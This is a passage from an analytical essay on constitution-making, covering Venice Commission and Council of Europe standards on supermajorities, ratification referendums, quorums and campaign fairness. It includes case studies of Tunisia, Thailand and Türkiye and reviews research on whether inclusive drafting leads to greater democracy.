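The Venice Commission expects governments to respect any qualified majority that the existing constitution requires, even when they are adopting a wholly new one, as it advised Ukraine. Its *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation*, which concerns Hungary, explains that qualified majorities exist to make the majority and the opposition seek broad agreement. A coalition that already has the votes defeats this purpose if it does not seek that agreement. The party with 102 of 150 seats would therefore have a duty to negotiate, but its opponents would not have the votes to enforce it.

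The Commission does not want supermajorities for everything, and in the same opinion it calls them an unnecessary hurdle for technical changes to electoral law. When Bulgaria was amending its constitution, the Commission recommended ways to break the deadlock if parliament could not reach a two-thirds majority, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Venice Commission with recommendations on draft amendments to the Constitution*. Georgia's earlier rule required two votes three months apart. Civil.ge reports the Commission's view that this rule gave only limited protection but was "probably the best possible option at this stage".

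The Commission's 2010 report on constitutional amendment did not recommend a single model for every country, and the Commission has set no general threshold for a specially elected assembly. States can choose the fraction, the quorum, the deadlock rule and whether absent members count. An assembly with a quorum of half its members could therefore advertise a two-thirds rule, apply it only to members present, and adopt a constitution with the votes of a third of its members.

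## What makes a ratification referendum valid

After an assembly adopts a constitution, many countries hold a ratification referendum, a popular vote on whether the finished text takes effect. Elkins and Hudson found in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective* that voters had ratified 69 of the 194 national constitutions in force in 2018. The practice has spread since 1990, but the Council of Europe's Revised Code leaves the choice to each country, as does the Venice Commission's 2010 report on constitutional amendment. Neither document recommends or discourages referendums. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Promoting the revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2024) restates this position while recommending the Code to national parliaments. South Africa's 1996 constitution is therefore consistent with the Code on this point, even though it was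 not put to a popular vote. The rules below apply only once a government decides to hold a referendum.

### The question, the law and the people in charge

The question must be clear, and it must not mislead voters or suggest an answer. "Do you approve the draft constitution?" would pass, but adding "which will end corruption" would make it fail, because it mentions a supposed benefit of a yes vote. Voters must also know the legal effect of the result, including whether a yes vote completes the process or only begins it. This would help avoid confusion like that in Bangladesh over which reforms were binding. If voters are deciding on a general proposal rather than a finished text, the Council of Europe wants rules in place beforehand on how parliament must carry it out.

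An impartial body must check the wording before the vote. Elkins and Hudson give the example of a question originally proposed in a British bill, "Do you think the UK should be a member of the European Union?" The Electoral Commission thought this was leading, and confusing because it did not make clear that the UK was already a member. The 2016 ballot paper instead spelled out "remain" and "leave" as the two answers. Under the Code, voters should generally be able to answer yes or no or cast a blank vote. This format is simple, but the British case suggests that a yes-or-no question can favour one side.

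Countries with a long tradition of impartial officials may let those officials run the referendum. Others need independent commissions at every level down to the polling station, and whoever appoints the members must not be able to dismiss them at will. Observers should be able to assess the referendum question and the campaign as well as the voting and counting.

The Code requires that an appeal body have the power to annul the result where irregularities may have affected the outcome. Suppose "yes" wins by 40,000 votes, and officials in one district turned 15,000 "no" votes into "yes" votes. Correcting this would reduce the lead by 30,000, so the result would stand. If they had changed 25,000 votes, "no" would have won. This rule is the closest the Code comes to a test for an invalid referendum, since it does not rank its other rules or specify how many breaches are too many. The test works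 better for fraud at polling stations than for a biased question or a captured electoral commission, because nobody can count the votes those changed.

Referendum rules should be set out in a statute or higher law, and governments should not write them for a particular vote. If a government changes the basic rules, such as who may vote or who runs the referendum, it should wait a year before applying the changes. The Code exempts rules in the constitution or another superior law because a government usually needs opposition votes to change them. This reasoning fails where one party has enough seats to amend the constitution alone, as Fidesz had in Hungary.

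At least four weeks must pass between calling the referendum and holding it. The Council of Europe would prefer much longer, and advises that the whole process last at least several months before the vote. Voters should receive the text and a balanced explanation of it at least two weeks before the vote. The Code also advises against holding a referendum about an institution on the same day as an election to it. Bangladesh held both on the same day in February 2026, when voters elected a parliament and voted on reforms to it.

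### One vote on a whole constitution

The unity of content rule requires the provisions in each question to be intrinsically connected. Voters who like one proposal and dislike another should not have to accept or reject both. The rule does not apply to the total revision of a constitution, which inherently covers many unrelated subjects, so a government may put a whole constitution to voters as one yes-or-no question.

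Suppose 100 people vote on a draft that adds a bill of rights and removes the limit on presidential terms. All 100 want the bill of rights. Forty also want to remove the term limit, so they vote yes. Another 25 want to keep the limit but care more about the bill of rights, so they vote yes too. The other 35 also want to keep the limit and care more about that, so they vote no. The draft passes by 65 votes to 35, although 60 of the 100 voters oppose removing the term limit and would have defeated that change in a separate vote.

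Combining provisions can also defeat a draft whose parts are all popular. If 100 voters are considering a draft with three provisions, each provision might have 20 opponents who would reject the whole draft over it. If no voter opposes more than one provision, each provision has 80 supporters, but the draft loses 60 to 40. Canada's government may have feared something like this in 1992, when it put the Charlottetown Accord, a package of constitutional changes, to voters. Elkins and Hudson cite research suggesting that the government worded the question very generally to draw attention away from the details. About 54 percent of voters rejected the accord.

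The exception gives a lot of power to whoever decides what goes into the draft. It also covers more than new constitutions, because the Code treats a revision of several chapters as equivalent to a total revision. A government that wants to combine two unrelated amendments could do so by changing a few more chapters. The Code addresses this by noting that total revision often requires a more complicated procedure. That is true in Spain, for example, but it gives no protection where the procedure for replacing a constitution is easy or does not exist.

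The exception still makes sense because the parts of a constitution depend on each other. If voters approved a powerful president but rejected the court meant to restrain the office, they would create a system that nobody had proposed. Some countries have compromised by putting a few questions to voters separately. Iceland's 2012 referendum asked about the draft as a whole and then about five contested points. On one of these, 57 percent wanted the constitution to provide for a national church, which the draft had left to ordinary law. Bolivians voted on their constitution in 2009 and separately on the maximum size of landholdings. Brazil adopted its constitution in 1988 and five years later let voters choose between a president and a prime minister, and between a republic and a monarchy.

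Asking voters about each amendment separately does not help much if the vote itself is unfair. Azerbaijan put 29 questions to voters in 2016, and according to the official results every one passed.

### Turnout quorums, approval quorums and boycotts

A turnout quorum makes a referendum valid only if a minimum share of registered voters take part. An approval quorum requires a minimum share of all registered voters to vote yes. The Council of Europe generally advises against both, but accepts an approval quorum for matters of fundamental constitutional significance.

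The objection to turnout quorums is that they reward opponents for staying at home. The Code gives the example of an electorate in which 48 percent support a proposal, 5 percent oppose it and 47 percent do not intend to vote. The table shows the result under different rules if the opponents vote no and if they boycott.

| Rule | Opponents vote no | Opponents boycott |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum | Passes, 48 to 5 | Passes, 48 to 0 |
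| Turnout quorum of 50% | Passes, with 53% turnout | Fails, with 48% turnout |
| Approval quorum of 40% | Passes, with 48% in favour | Passes, with 48% in favour |
| Approval quorum of 50% | Fails, with 48% in favour | Fails, with 48% in favour |

Under either a turnout quorum or an approval quorum, a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes. A turnout quorum also requires that at least a set share of registered voters vote yes or no, so an extra no vote can help a proposal pass. For example, suppose the quorum is 50 percent, 48 percent of registered voters vote yes, and another 5 percent oppose the proposal. It passes if those opponents vote no, but fails if they stay home. An approval quorum instead requires that at least a set share of registered voters vote yes. An extra no vote can then only hurt the proposal, so opponents gain nothing by staying home.

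Colombia's 2003 referendum shows how a turnout requirement can work in practice. Elkins and Hudson report strong support among those who voted on its 15 questions, but only one question met the legal requirement of valid votes from more than a quarter of registered voters. Opponents had urged people to abstain.

The drawback of an approval quorum is that every abstention counts against the proposal. If turnout is 60 percent, a 40 percent approval quorum requires two thirds of voters to vote yes. In 1939 nearly 92 percent of Danish voters approved a new constitution, but they made up only about 44.5 percent of the electorate, and the law required 45. The Code warns that such a majority will feel deprived of victory without good reason. It also notes that either type of quorum tempts officials to falsify turnout.

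Because of these objections, the Code accepts approval quorums only in exceptional cases, such as a change from parliamentary to strongly presidential government. It sets no figure, so a country could choose a low quorum that blocks only constitutions with very little support.

### Tunisia's referendum of 2022

In March 2022 President Kais Saied dissolved the Tunisian parliament, which he had suspended the year before. He then appointed a commission to prepare a new constitution, with one committee of law deans and another drawn from unions and civic associations. Political parties had no seats. The commission was due to report to him by 20 June. Its head, the jurist Sadok Belaïd, later disowned the text that Saied published.

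At the European Union's request, the Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the Constitutional and Legislative Framework on the Referendum* (2022) examined Tunisia's plans two months before the vote. Its main concern was the electoral authority, whose nine members Parliament had previously elected. Under a decree of 21 April, Saied appointed all seven members of a new board, choosing three freely and the others from lists of nominees. If too few members attended a meeting, a second could be held a day later with any number present, so the three he had chosen freely could make decisions alone. The Venice Commission thought this was worse than abolishing the authority, because it preserved a fiction of independent control. The Doha Institute's *Tunisia Constitutional Referendum* similarly argues that Saied knew an independent body would limit his interference.

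The government replied that most of the new members had experience of running elections and that the old authority had needed reform. Its foreign minister also argued that the 2014 constitution had led the country into a serious governance crisis. The Commission accepted that the country had been in a deep political crisis, but it wanted a newly elected parliament to make any changes to the authority, and the old board to run the referendum.

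The ballot question asked whether voters agreed with the draft, which is hard to object to. The timetable was worse, although it met the Code's four-week minimum. Saied called the referendum on 25 May for 25 July, 61 days later. However, the text did not appear until 30 June, 25 days before the vote, and a corrected version with 46 changes followed on 8 July. The minimum runs from the day a government calls the vote, so a government can meet it before publishing the text. A better rule would count from the day the final text appears.

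Tunisian law required the president to publish the draft together with the decree calling the vote. On the day he called it, Saied issued another decree waiving this requirement for this referendum only, the kind of change the Code's rule on stable law is meant to prevent. The law also did not specify whether the result was binding or what would happen if voters said no. The Venice Commission wanted an explicit guarantee that the 2014 constitution would remain in force after a no vote. It concluded that a credible and legitimate referendum on 25 July was not realistic, but Saied went ahead with the vote.

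The International Commission of Jurists reported a turnout of 30.5 percent in Tunisia's referendum, with 94.6 percent voting yes and 5.4 percent voting no, so about 29 percent of registered voters voted yes and less than 2 percent voted no. The text would have failed under a 50 percent turnout quorum or a 40 percent approval quorum, but passed under a 25 percent approval quorum. Tunisia had no quorum, although the Venice Commission had suggested an approval quorum, which it thought "all the more desirable" because the text had not come from a transparent and inclusive process in parliament.

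Much of the opposition boycotted the vote. Because there was no minimum turnout, the boycott could not defeat the constitution, and it made the official majority look very large. To win, the no side would have needed about two in five of those who stayed home to vote no, which was probably unachievable. Opponents also had little reason to trust the authority counting the votes, so a boycott may have been their best way to deny the result legitimacy.

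In Egypt's referendum of December 2012, turnout was similar to Tunisia's, but the opposition had called for a no vote and the yes share was only 63.8 percent. The yes share of those voting therefore depends heavily on what the opposition does. As a share of all eligible voters, support was about 21 percent in Egypt and 29 percent in Tunisia, a much smaller difference than in the share of votes cast.

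Tunisia also shows a weakness in the test for annulment. The margin was 94.6% to 5.4%, so no plausible counting error could have changed the outcome. The serious faults came before the count, in who wrote the text, who ran the vote and how late the text appeared.

### How much a yes vote proves

Voters rarely reject a new constitution. Elkins and Hudson collected 644 referendum questions from 1789 to 2016 and found that 168 of 179 new constitutions (94 percent) passed, with an average yes vote of 84 percent. Amendments passed 61 percent of the time.

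A high pass rate does not by itself show that the votes were unfair. Governments may put a constitution to voters only when they expect to win. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced texts requiring a referendum for amendments, and half of the 68 never went to voters. If governments avoid referendums they would lose, the approvals may still reflect real consent. But undemocratic governments also replace constitutions more often, and some of them control the result. Voters who have no clear opinion of a text of 10,000 or 20,000 words may also tend to vote yes, and they may feel they have little to lose if they see the existing constitution as a failure.

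Approval in a referendum is good evidence of consent only where the government could have lost. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all draft constitutions have real majority support, and a fair vote approves 95 percent of those drafts and 10 percent of the others. A yes vote then raises the probability that a draft has majority support from 50 percent to about 90 percent. If the government can also get 90 percent of the unsupported drafts approved, a yes vote raises that probability to only 51 percent.

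Some governments have unexpectedly lost ratification referendums. Of the 11 rejected constitutions, Elkins and Hudson count four that ambitious leaders or autocratic regimes put to a vote they could apparently have avoided: in Uruguay in 1980, Seychelles in 1992, Albania in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2000. Uruguay's military regime put some of its changes into effect anyway. In five other cases the government had little choice about holding the referendum. Chilean voters have since rejected two more drafts, the first by about 62 percent in September 2022 and the second by about 56 percent in December 2023. Shortly before the first vote, Hudson wrote for International IDEA that a rejection would be a remarkably rare event.

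Two governments lost constitutional referendums within two weeks of each other in 2026. On 22 and 23 March, Italians rejected an amendment to separate the careers of judges and prosecutors. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* puts the no vote at 53.75 percent and notes that no quorum applied. Turnout was 58.9 percent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026). JURIST's *Italy voters reject judicial reform in constitutional referendum* dates the decree calling the referendum to 13 January, almost ten weeks before the vote, so the timetable comfortably met the Code's minimum.

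On 4 April, voters in the Maldives rejected an amendment to hold presidential and parliamentary elections together, which would also have shortened the current parliament's term. International IDEA's *Constitutional referendum held alongside local elections fails* (2026) reports 68.7 percent against on a turnout of 75 percent. Parliament, which has 93 members, had passed the amendment with 72 votes, according to The Wire's *Maldives rejects simultaneous polls, opposition wins more local seats*, so most members had either misjudged public opinion or disregarded it. The Maldives President's Office (2026) cites a referendum statute from 2025, which may have been too recent for the Code's one-year rule. If so, the breach did not stop voters from defeating the government.

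These results show that a government with a majority in parliament can still lose, but they do little to weaken the 94 percent figure, because both votes were on amendments. Kazakhstan's voters approved a new constitution a week before Italy's vote. The Maldives result also fits Elkins and Hudson's finding that amendments are less likely to pass when the vote falls on the same day as an election. They suspect that a larger and more representative electorate is harder for a government to control.

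A no vote can also be hard to interpret. Rainsford (2026), in *Italian voters reject proposed judicial reforms in referendum*, writes that Italy's referendum turned into a vote on Giorgia Meloni's government. Some Italians who rejected the amendment may not have objected to separating judges from prosecutors.

### Tierney's defence of referendums

Stephen Tierney, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Edinburgh, answers the main objections to referendums in *Constitutional Referendums* (2012). Critics worry that elites control them, that voters do not deliberate, and that majorities can override minorities. Tierney thinks these problems come mostly from how governments have run referendums, and that better rules can reduce them. He gives special weight to votes on new constitutions, in which he sees the people acting as "original constitutional authors" (quoted in Elkins and Hudson).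 Governments almost never lose these votes, so it matters a lot whether his replies are sound.

Elite control is a concern because a government can choose the question, the date and the rules to suit itself. Tierney replies that legislation can take many of these decisions away from the government, for example by having an independent commission test the question. The Revised Code takes much the same approach. The argument is convincing for Britain, where the Electoral Commission got the wording of the EU question changed, but less so for Tunisia, where the president replaced the electoral authority. Governments also usually still decide whether to hold a referendum, unless the constitution requires one.

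Tierney thinks citizens can deliberate well in a referendum if they have enough time and information, and if some of them take part before anyone settles the question, though critics say a referendum merely adds up opinions people already held. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked about 160 citizens, most of them chosen by lot, to study its electoral system and propose a new one. Their proposal won 57.7 percent in a referendum the following year, short of the 60 percent it needed. The assembly is good evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical subject over several months, but weaker evidence about the other voters, who had only the campaign to learn from and would find a whole constitution much harder to judge.

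On majoritarianism, Tierney points out that parliaments also decide by majority, and that a referendum can require more than a simple majority. In Australia, an amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. Only eight of 44 proposals had passed by 2016. The Council of Europe accepts such double majorities in federal and regional states. Double majorities protect minorities concentrated in particular territories, but not a religious group that makes up 5 percent of the population in every region.

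To protect such groups, the Code limits what a government may put to a vote. A text that violates human rights or international law should not be put to a referendum, however many voters would support it. A court or independent body has to be able to enforce that limit. Tunisia had neither in 2022, because Saied had abolished the interim body that reviewed laws in the absence of a constitutional court.

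## Media freedom and equal campaigning before the vote

If the media carry only one side of a campaign, an accurate count may not show how people would have voted after hearing both. Suppose 100 people vote on a draft that lengthens the president's term. Forty-five have read it, and they vote 20 for and 25 against. The other 55 rely on television. If television presents both sides, 25 of them vote yes and 30 vote no, and the draft loses by 45 votes to 55. If it presents only the government's case, 40 of them vote yes and 15 vote no, and the draft wins by 60 to 40.

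### What the Code requires

Under Guideline II.2 of the Council of Europe's Revised Code, a democratic referendum requires freedom of expression, freedom of the press, freedom of movement within the country, freedom of assembly, and freedom of association for political purposes. A referendum held without these freedoms does not meet this requirement, even if polling day is well organised.

The Code's media rules are strictest for public broadcasters, which must give supporters and opponents equal access to programmes on the campaign. Public broadcasters' news coverage must also be balanced, but it may reflect how many parties support each side or how well those parties did in elections. Private broadcasters must offer both sides at least some access and sell them advertising on the same terms.

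The exception for news reflects a disagreement about fairness. Cheryl Gillan's 2019 report for PACE contrasts dividing resources equally between the sides with dividing them in proportion to each side's support. Ireland comes close to strict equality, and critics say this creates "false balance" on uncontroversial proposals, such as a 2011 amendment that allowed cuts to judges' pay. But proportional coverage works poorly for new constitutions, because a party with 70 percent of the seats could get most of the news coverage for its own text, even though the referendum is supposed to test whether voters agree with that party.

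Voters must receive a balanced explanation at least two weeks before the vote, either as a report that includes the opposing view or as material from both campaigns. An impartial body must provide it. The Code is less clear about who should write the report, since its explanatory memorandum says the best solution is for "the authorities" to provide one. Gillan thought it unrealistic to expect balanced material from a government or parliament that had taken a side. She described Ireland's alternative, in which a separate commission for each referendum, chaired by a senior judge, sent every voter a leaflet. Critics of this approach wanted more than the leaflet's explanation of the proposal's legal effects.

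Authorities may not spend public money on campaigning. If the state subsidises campaigns, both sides must have adequate funding. Campaigners must disclose their funding, including contributions in kind, before the vote. The 2007 code required transparent funding. The Council of Europe has since added that voters should be able to identify the origin of campaign messages, and that internet companies should give access to data on paid political advertising.

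This addition responds to what Gillan's report called "dark ads", online advertisements that only the people they target can see. A campaign could use them to promise a strong presidency to one group and a weak one to another, and its opponents might never find out. Data on paid advertising would help expose this, but would not cover a network of accounts posting the same message without paying for it.

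### How far officials may campaign

Public authorities may argue for or against the proposal in a referendum, although they must stay completely neutral between candidates in an election. This difference is reasonable because voters may want to know what the government thinks of a draft constitution, while officials who campaign in an election are using their office to help someone win or keep power. Under the Code, authorities in a referendum should still be objective and give voters the information they need, and they may not engage in "excessive, one-sided campaigning".

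The ban on public money is the easier part to apply. A minister may defend the draft in an interview or at a rally that a party pays for, but the ministry may not buy posters supporting it. A president who asks for a yes vote while opening a new bridge is a harder case, because the ceremony might have taken place anyway, but the state paid for the stage and the publicity. One useful test is whether an opponent could have had the same platform.

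The Code does not specify how much campaigning is excessive. In 2019 Gillan found that governments complied less with the rules on official campaigning than with any other part of the old code. Drawing partly on replies from 38 states, she identified only seven with clear rules on government impartiality. The United Kingdom's ban on publicly funded campaigning covered only the last four weeks before a vote, although campaigns usually last much longer. The Revised Code applies the duty of neutrality throughout the campaign period.

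The case for letting officials take sides is weakest when the text would increase their own powers. A president campaigning for a stronger presidency has much the same interest as a candidate, so the stricter election rule would fit better, but the Code makes no exception for such cases.

### Thailand in 2016

The Thai junta that took power in May 2014 appointed the 21 people who wrote the draft constitution. In April 2016 its appointed legislature passed a Referendum Act by 171 votes to one. Section 61 made it a crime to try to influence voters by spreading material that was false, offensive, rude, inciting or threatening. Offenders faced up to ten years in prison, a fine of 200,000 baht (about $5,700) and the loss of their voting rights for up to ten years.

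*Roadblock to Democracy* (2016), by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, describes how the Election Commission went further by issuing a list of "dos and don'ts" that prohibited campaigning to influence voters, as well as debates that did not include a government agency.

Thailand's Constitutional Court upheld section 61 in June 2016. The court's *Summary of Constitutional Court Ruling No. 4/2559 (2016)* (2016) sets out what prosecutors had to prove, including that the material was false, offensive, or had one of the other listed faults. By that test, a polite and accurate leaflet urging a no vote would have been legal. But the judges also said that people expressing opinions must not intend to induce others to vote one way or another, which would rule out campaigning for either side.

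The authorities did not apply the restrictions evenly. Human Rights Watch reports that the government denied opponents equal access to state media, while FIDH describes considerable official spending to promote the draft. The government said it had been "receptive to all views", according to the Bangkok Post's *Tough referendum law in effect*.

Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, a legal aid group, counted at least 207 people charged by mid-December 2016. Of these, 143 had tried to set up centres to monitor the referendum, 36 had expressed opinions on the draft or had leaflets and other documents opposing it, and 19 had sent letters against it. Eleven had organised a discussion at a university, and three had torn up ballot papers. These figures add up to more than 207 because five people faced two cases each. Many of the charges were brought under the junta's general ban on political gatherings,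 so counting only charges under the Referendum Act would understate the repression.

Some courts later rejected the charges. Prachatai's *2016 referendum* reports that a court acquitted four activists and a Prachatai journalist in January 2018, almost 18 months after the referendum. Prosecutors had charged them over a campaign against the draft.

Thailand's constitution passed on 7 August 2016 with about 61 percent of the vote, on a turnout of about 59 percent. About 58 percent of voters also agreed to let an appointed Senate help choose the prime minister. Nearly two in five voters rejected the constitution despite the restrictions on campaigning, so clearly many people had formed their own view. It would have failed if about one voter in nine had switched from yes to no. A free campaign might have changed that many votes, but there is no way to tell from the result.

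### Türkiye in 2017

On 16 April 2017, Türkiye voted on constitutional amendments that replaced its parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. The country was under a state of emergency that the government had declared in July 2016, after a coup attempt that killed at least 241 people. According to OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey Constitutional Referendum 16 April 2017* (2017), the authorities had since closed 158 media outlets, and 150 journalists were in detention on the day of the vote.

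Under the law, supporters of the amendments could have up to 70 minutes of free airtime and opponents 40. Each party in parliament had 20 minutes on the public broadcaster, the ruling party had another ten, and the president could make two ten-minute speeches. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan officially gave up his final slot, but two days before the vote two public channels each broadcast an interview with him lasting more than an hour and a half.

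The observers monitored five television channels and three newspapers. The yes campaign received 76 percent of the airtime and 77.5 percent of the newspaper space, and this coverage was mostly positive in tone. The no campaign received roughly a quarter of the coverage, mostly neutral in tone. The two parties behind the amendments held 357 of the 550 seats in parliament, or 65 percent, so the yes campaign's share of coverage exceeded even its share of seats. The pro-Kurdish HDP, which opposed the amendments, had 11 percent of the seats but received 0.6 percent of the coverage.

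Türkiye's own broadcasting regulator also found a strong bias. It reported 70 violations between 16 February and 29 March, 62 of which favoured the yes campaign. The electoral board took no action, because an emergency decree in February had removed its power to punish private broadcasters for biased coverage.

Erdoğan campaigned almost daily, although the constitution then required the president to be non-partisan. Observers saw him campaign while opening public works, and some local authorities cancelled classes or provided free transport on the days of his visits. This use of public resources went well beyond what the Code allows, since opponents could not have obtained them. Erdoğan and the prime minister also compared "No" voters to terrorists. Police arrested many "No" campaigners, and the HDP's two leaders were in prison. But according to official figures, 45 of the 67 campaign incidents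 directed at political parties targeted the ruling party.

OSCE/ODIHR concluded that Turkey's constitutional referendum "took place on an unlevel playing field", although officials generally ran the technical side well. *Observation of the referendum on the constitutional amendments in Turkey* (Preda, 2017) reports that the Venice Commission had warned in March that the state of emergency did not provide a proper democratic setting for a constitutional referendum. The Commission declined to send an adviser with the parliamentary observers because it had already criticised both the text and the process.

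A vote held under a state of emergency can still be fair. France elected a president under one in spring 2017, and its opposition parties campaigned freely. The stronger objection to Türkiye's referendum that same spring is that the government used its emergency powers to close media outlets and weaken the rules on fair coverage.

Erdoğan rejected the criticism, telling the observers to know their place and calling their report politically motivated. Preda, who led the parliamentary delegation, deplored that the president and the foreign minister had publicly questioned the mission's integrity. The head of the electoral board, Sadi Güven, defended a late decision to accept disputed ballots, according to IBTimes UK's *OSCE observers say Turkey referendum was plagued by inequality and biased media*. Neither Erdoğan's remarks nor Güven's addressed the airtime figures.

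The amendments passed with 51.41 percent of the vote on a turnout of 85.43 percent. They would have failed if three voters in 200 had switched from yes to no. The restrictions on campaigning were milder than in Thailand, but they are more likely to have changed the outcome because the vote was so close. Still, the no side won almost half of the vote with about a quarter of the coverage, so a campaign's share of airtime is a poor predictor of its share of votes.

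### Measuring media freedom

Monitors measure airtime by choosing a sample of channels, timing the coverage of each side and recording its tone. This produces exact figures that other researchers can check, but only for the period and outlets in the sample. In Türkiye the monitoring began on 25 March, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey, Constitutional Referendum 16 April 2017 Interim Report* (2017), so it covered only about the last three weeks of the campaign. The sample also could not include outlets the government had already closed. Monitors could therefore find perfectly balanced coverage even if a government had shut every critical station, as long as the remaining stations gave both sides equal time.

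The effect of legal restrictions depends heavily on how officials apply them. Thailand's Referendum Act expressly protected opinions expressed in good faith, and section 61 could look like a ban on abuse rather than on campaigning. The Election Commission's list and the arrests made the section's effect clearer.

Arrest and prosecution figures show how the authorities enforce the law, but they depend heavily on what researchers count. The Nation's *Referendum is over but dozens fighting charges* (2016) reports that at least 44 people were charged under Thailand's Referendum Act, while Human Rights Watch's *Thailand New Charter Enshrines Military Rule* (2016) reports at least 120 arrests. According to Khaosod English's *Charter critics still face prosecution one year later* (2017), the Thai group iLaw counted 203 people still facing prosecution after a year. That count is hard to reconcile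 with the figure of at least 143 that a lawyers' group gave in December 2016, after cases against 57 people had been dropped.

A low number of arrests can also mean that people are too frightened to break the rules. When journalists avoid a subject, there is no court record and no broadcast for airtime monitors to measure. The best evidence of self-censorship often comes from journalists themselves. In Türkiye, the newspapers *Cumhuriyet* and *Sözcü* told OSCE/ODIHR that they censored their own coverage. A local paper in Adana covered the yes campaign because it needed the ruling party's advertising, which neither arrest figures nor the text of the law would show. But the journalists who are most afraid probably don't talk about it.

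Some researchers try to measure self-censorship directly by surveying experts. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks specialists on each country to rate how far journalists censor themselves on politically sensitive subjects. It also asks about government censorship and the harassment of journalists. A statistical model then combines the answers, adjusts for some experts grading more harshly than others, and estimates the uncertainty in the resulting scores.

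These ratings can capture pressure that the other measures miss, and they allow comparisons between countries and over time. But they are judgments, and experts who already think a government is becoming authoritarian may rate its media more harshly. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng similarly warned in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that changes in coders' standards could explain some of the apparent worldwide decline in democracy. V-Dem's ratings also usually describe a whole country over a whole year, so they cannot show whether a three-week campaign was fair. An assessor would still need to know which outlets had closed, what the others broadcast, and what their journalists were afraid to report.

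## Whether inclusive processes produce more democratic states

Researchers can also use country-wide ratings like V-Dem's to compare a country's level of democracy before and after it adopted a new constitution. The results matter particularly to opposition parties, which have no clear right under international law to a place among the drafters.

In 2014 the scholar Donald Horowitz said there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that public participation made constitutions more durable or more democratic. Earlier studies had mixed results. Jennifer Widner found no link between public consultation and better protection of political rights. John Carey found that democracy tended to rise in the three years after more inclusive drafting, but he did not adjust for other differences between countries. ConstitutionNet's guidance paper *Practical Considerations for Public Participation in Constitution-Building*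 says that much of what people think they know about the subject is still theoretical.

### Participation at three stages

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, set out to supply the missing evidence. They collected 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011, and divided the making of each into three stages: drafting, debate and ratification. The drafting stage, which they later renamed "convening", mainly concerns who chose the drafters and how. They scored each stage 0 if the executive or ruling party controlled it, 1 if it fell in between, and 2 if the public had a real chance to shape it. A constitution's total could therefore range from 0 to 6, and the average was 2.5.

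The study used two indices to measure democracy over the following decade. Polity runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to +10 for the most democratic, while the Unified Democracy Score combines several existing indices. The choice of index makes a large difference. Democracy rose after 73 of the constitutions and fell or stayed the same after 45 according to Polity, but it rose after only 51 and fell or stayed the same after 72 according to the Unified Democracy Score.

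Countries that scored 0 for participation had an average Polity score of −3.2, and those that scored 6 averaged +5.3. Some of that gap could come from wealth, region or past democracy. After adjusting for these and several other factors, Eisenstadt and colleagues found that each extra point of participation went with a Polity score 1.2 to 1.7 points higher. The difference between the bottom and top of their participation scale would therefore be seven to ten points, which is very large on Polity's 20-point scale. Missing data reduced the sample to between 63 and 78 constitutions.

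Openness at the drafting stage had the clearest association with later democracy. More open drafting was associated with a Polity score 2.2 to 3.2 points higher, while the estimates for debate and ratification were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Only 17 constitutions had a fully open drafting stage, and democracy improved after 82 percent of them, compared with 45 percent of constitutions whose process was open only at the later stages.

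Eisenstadt and colleagues explain this mainly by what an early opening reveals about a ruler. A president who lets others choose the drafters gives up some control before knowing what the text will contain, so opponents have a reason to take the process seriously. If the president instead appoints the drafters and consults the public later, he or she can present a finished bargain for comment, and groups left out at the start may have no way back in. On this account, a referendum cannot make up for a closed start, which they call an "original sin". Elster had given more weight to a popular vote after a national debate than to direct public input into drafting.

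The finding that participation matters overall is stronger than the finding that drafting matters most. In the first three years after adoption, the estimate was 2.24 Polity points for drafting and 1.11 for debate, with standard errors of 1.06 and 1.42. The gap between the two estimates is about the size of the standard errors, which measure how far each estimate might be off by chance. Ratification was also statistically significantly associated with the Unified Democracy Score about nine years after adoption, although the article's text describes only drafting as significant.

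Some of the examples in the accepted manuscript are also wrong. It describes Morocco in 2011 and Burma in 2008 as having held no referendum, though both did, and Hungary's 2011 constitution as approved by referendum, though parliament alone adopted it. If the data contain the same mistakes, they would tend to hide any real effect of ratification. The results are therefore a good reason not to rely on a referendum alone, but only weak evidence that referendums make no difference.

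The political scientists Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in the working paper *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, object to what the scores count as participation. A drafting stage qualifies as fully open if it has systematic input from civic groups, strong transparency, or drafters chosen in a free and fair special election. They point out that such an election puts representatives, not citizens, in charge. Bulgaria's voters, for example, elected the assembly that wrote the 1991 constitution but had no direct part in the process after that. Some of the apparent benefit of public participation may therefore come from having competing parties involved in the drafting.

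### Inclusion against participation

In *Being There Is Half the Battle*, Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019) tested public participation and the inclusion of organised groups against each other, using 195 constitutions from a period of about 40 years. They found that inclusion was followed by larger gains in democracy. This substantially revises the 2015 article, which both had helped write.

Eisenstadt and Maboudi were partly trying to explain why Iceland, Egypt and Chile each consulted thousands of people but did not end up with a lasting new constitution. Iceland and Egypt used social media, while Chile held focus groups and workshops in 2016. Eisenstadt and Maboudi argue that individual opinions have little effect unless organised groups take them up and bargain for them.

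*Participation, Inclusion, and the Democratic Content of Constitutions* (Maboudi 2020) measures inclusion separately from participation. It scores inclusion from 0 to 6 across the same three stages, mostly by looking for signs of exclusion, such as a boycott or a ban. Portugal's 1976 constitution scored 6 for inclusion because every major group from the Communists to the right took part throughout. It scored only 2 for participation because citizens elected the assembly but had no say in the text and no referendum on it. The table groups the 193 constitutions with complete data into three levels of inclusion and three of participation.

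| | Not inclusive | Partly inclusive | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No participation | 59 | 14 | 0 |
| Some participation | 50 | 31 | 23 |
| Broad participation | 1 | 2 | 13 |

Egypt's 2012 constitution is the only one with broad participation and no inclusion, and none has full inclusion and no participation. Most of the evidence for separating the effects of participation and inclusion therefore comes from the middle row, where participation varies less. A model can still estimate the two effects separately from these data, but a few coding decisions could change the estimates.

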